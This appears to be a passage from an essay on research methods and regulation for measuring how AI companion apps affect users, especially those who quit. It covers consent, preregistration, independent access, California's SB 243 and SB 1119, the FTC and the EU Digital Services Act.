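A record of 21 million accounts could be very useful for studying attrition, since it presumably includes many people who quit. But those people never agreed to let a buyer or a researcher look them up. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have had no right to collect some of the data, and that the court should settle this before any sale. Researchers likewise should not use such data unless users consent.

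The case is also a reason to keep the study separate from the company. If a university holds the survey answers and contact details, a bankrupt company can't sell them. The company would send the university only weekly usage totals, and the consent form would specify what happens to those if the company changes owners. If the company closes the app, the university can still follow the users and learn how they cope without it.

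### Why should anyone believe a company's result?

A company that sells AI companions has a strong interest in whether they appear to help users, and it can choose which results to publish. If it tests a feature with no effect on 20 unrelated measures of wellbeing, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. Preregistration limits this problem by having researchers publish their plan before any results arrive. The plan states the main outcome, when it will be measured, the estimand (the exact effect being estimated), who counts as a leaver, and the range of assumptions they will try for people whose data remain missing. Researchers should also commit to publishing their results by a set date, whatever they find.

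The report should then account for everyone from sign-up to outcome. The CONSORT flow diagram, standard for clinical trials, already has separate entries for people who stopped the treatment and people lost to follow-up. An extension for digital health led by Eysenbach also recommends charting how many participants are still using the product over time. For the cohort of 10,000 described above, the count after a year might look like this.

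| | Still using the companion | Left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the study | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Answered the ordinary survey | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
| Did not answer | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| Chosen at random for pursuit | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Answered when pursued | 26 | 214 | 240 |

The company should also publish a table showing how many accounts it opened in that period, how many of the account holders it invited and how many refused, with deaths listed separately. Readers could then calculate the worst-case bounds themselves, and the company couldn't quietly redefine its users as those who stayed for a month. The totals don't identify anyone, so privacy is not a reason to withhold them, though small groups may need to be combined.

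Outside researchers should also do the analysis. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments came from a project in which academics worked with Meta and had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar and the project's appointed observer, judged in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the research was rigorous but that the arrangement should not be a model for future research. The academics, unlike Meta's staff, did not know what data existed, which limited the questions they could think to ask. A study of AI companions would need full documentation of the company's data, and someone outside the company should draw the random samples.

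The contract should guarantee the right to publish before the study starts. The company could have a month to check a draft for users' private information, but no power to block publication. AI safety now has a precedent for this kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. These arrangements concern the safety of AI systems, and neither company has said they cover the wellbeing of users who quit.

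### Do current laws reach people who left?

California has gone further than most places in regulating AI companions. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may include only this information and no personal information, and the state will publish data from them.

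Researchers will learn little about long-term effects from these counts. A thousand referrals could come from a thousand people in trouble once or ten people in trouble a hundred times. The figures can also improve because users leave. Suppose 1,000 distressed users trigger two referrals each in one year, and half of them then quit because the chatbot has made them worse. The next year's count falls from 2,000 to 1,000, although nobody has recovered. An earlier draft of the bill would also have required independent audits with public summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law does not require them.

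A second law, SB 1119, replaces the rules for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that from July 2027 companies that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or substantially changed version. An assessment made before release can't include a year of outcomes from that version's users. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, but the audit reports submitted to the Attorney General stay confidential (California Legislature, *SB 1119*, 2026). A company that excludes minors avoids most of these duties, so it doesn't have to find out how the teenagers it removed are doing. The law leaves SB 243's annual reports unchanged.

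SB 1119 could still help researchers indirectly because it switches off lasting memory by default for children. This allows the same comparison around age 18 as Character.AI's limits on minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the rules rather than the effect of memory alone.

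The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer regulator, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm. The FTC can demand internal studies, so it may learn of any in which these companies followed users who left. But the order doesn't oblige companies to start following them. It also requires figures for daily and monthly active users, according to the trade site PPC Land. The monthly total can stay steady even when many users leave, because new ones replace them. The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and it does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

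The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers the strongest right to data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by regulators can request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks that include harm to mental wellbeing. But a service counts as very large only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Character.AI had 12 million worldwide, according to the filing that Smalley describes. Even where the right applies, it covers only data that the company already holds. Those data might show when people left, unless the company had erased their records, but not how they have fared since.

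None of these laws requires anyone to ask users how they are after they leave. A regulator could change that by requiring large companion services to invite a random sample of new users to an independent study, pay for the study, and publish the number of accounts. The companies would never need to see an individual's answers.

### Cost, delay and changing models

Small companies, which will object to the cost of such studies, can reduce it by enrolling fewer people and following up more thoroughly. For average wellbeing, this also gives a more precise estimate. If enrolling a person and sending the ordinary surveys costs $60, and pursuing a non-respondent costs another $100, the study of 10,000 people would cost $630,000 and have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. A study with the same response rates that enrolled 2,000 people and pursued all 1,200 non-respondents would cost $240,000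 and have a margin of about 0.25 points. Only studies of rare outcomes need tens of thousands of people, and those can rely mostly on records. A start-up with a few thousand users could share a study with its competitors.

Waiting a year for results is a more serious drawback, because companies and regulators have to make decisions in the meantime. But the first results from an inception cohort arrive after a week, and they include the early leavers whom other studies miss. If researchers enrol new people every month, they will get new one-year results every month after the first year. They can also test whether changes after a month predict changes after a year, and rely on early results only where they do. It would be unwise to assume that they do, because early effects may not last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones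 at the first session, by 2.6 points out of 100, but the researchers detected no advantage over the whole month. A company should not wait for a year of data before fixing an obvious danger.

By the time a one-year study ends, the company may have replaced the model several times. This matters less in a randomised trial of access, which measures the effect of a year's access to the companion, updates included. Researchers should record which version each person used and when, so they can compare people who signed up before and after a major update. The company can also keep a small holdout group on the old version for a time, provided that version is still safe.

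Results about features should also stay useful for longer than results about products. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking, by almost 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. They also placed these models on the same scale of warmth as the five versions in their trial, where −1 is the coldest version and +1 the warmest. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28. Researchers could place a new model on that scale within days and predict its effects from earlier trials. The prediction would fail if warmth affects people differently in a more capable model, or in one with a voice and a face, so each new generation of companions would still need its own cohort.
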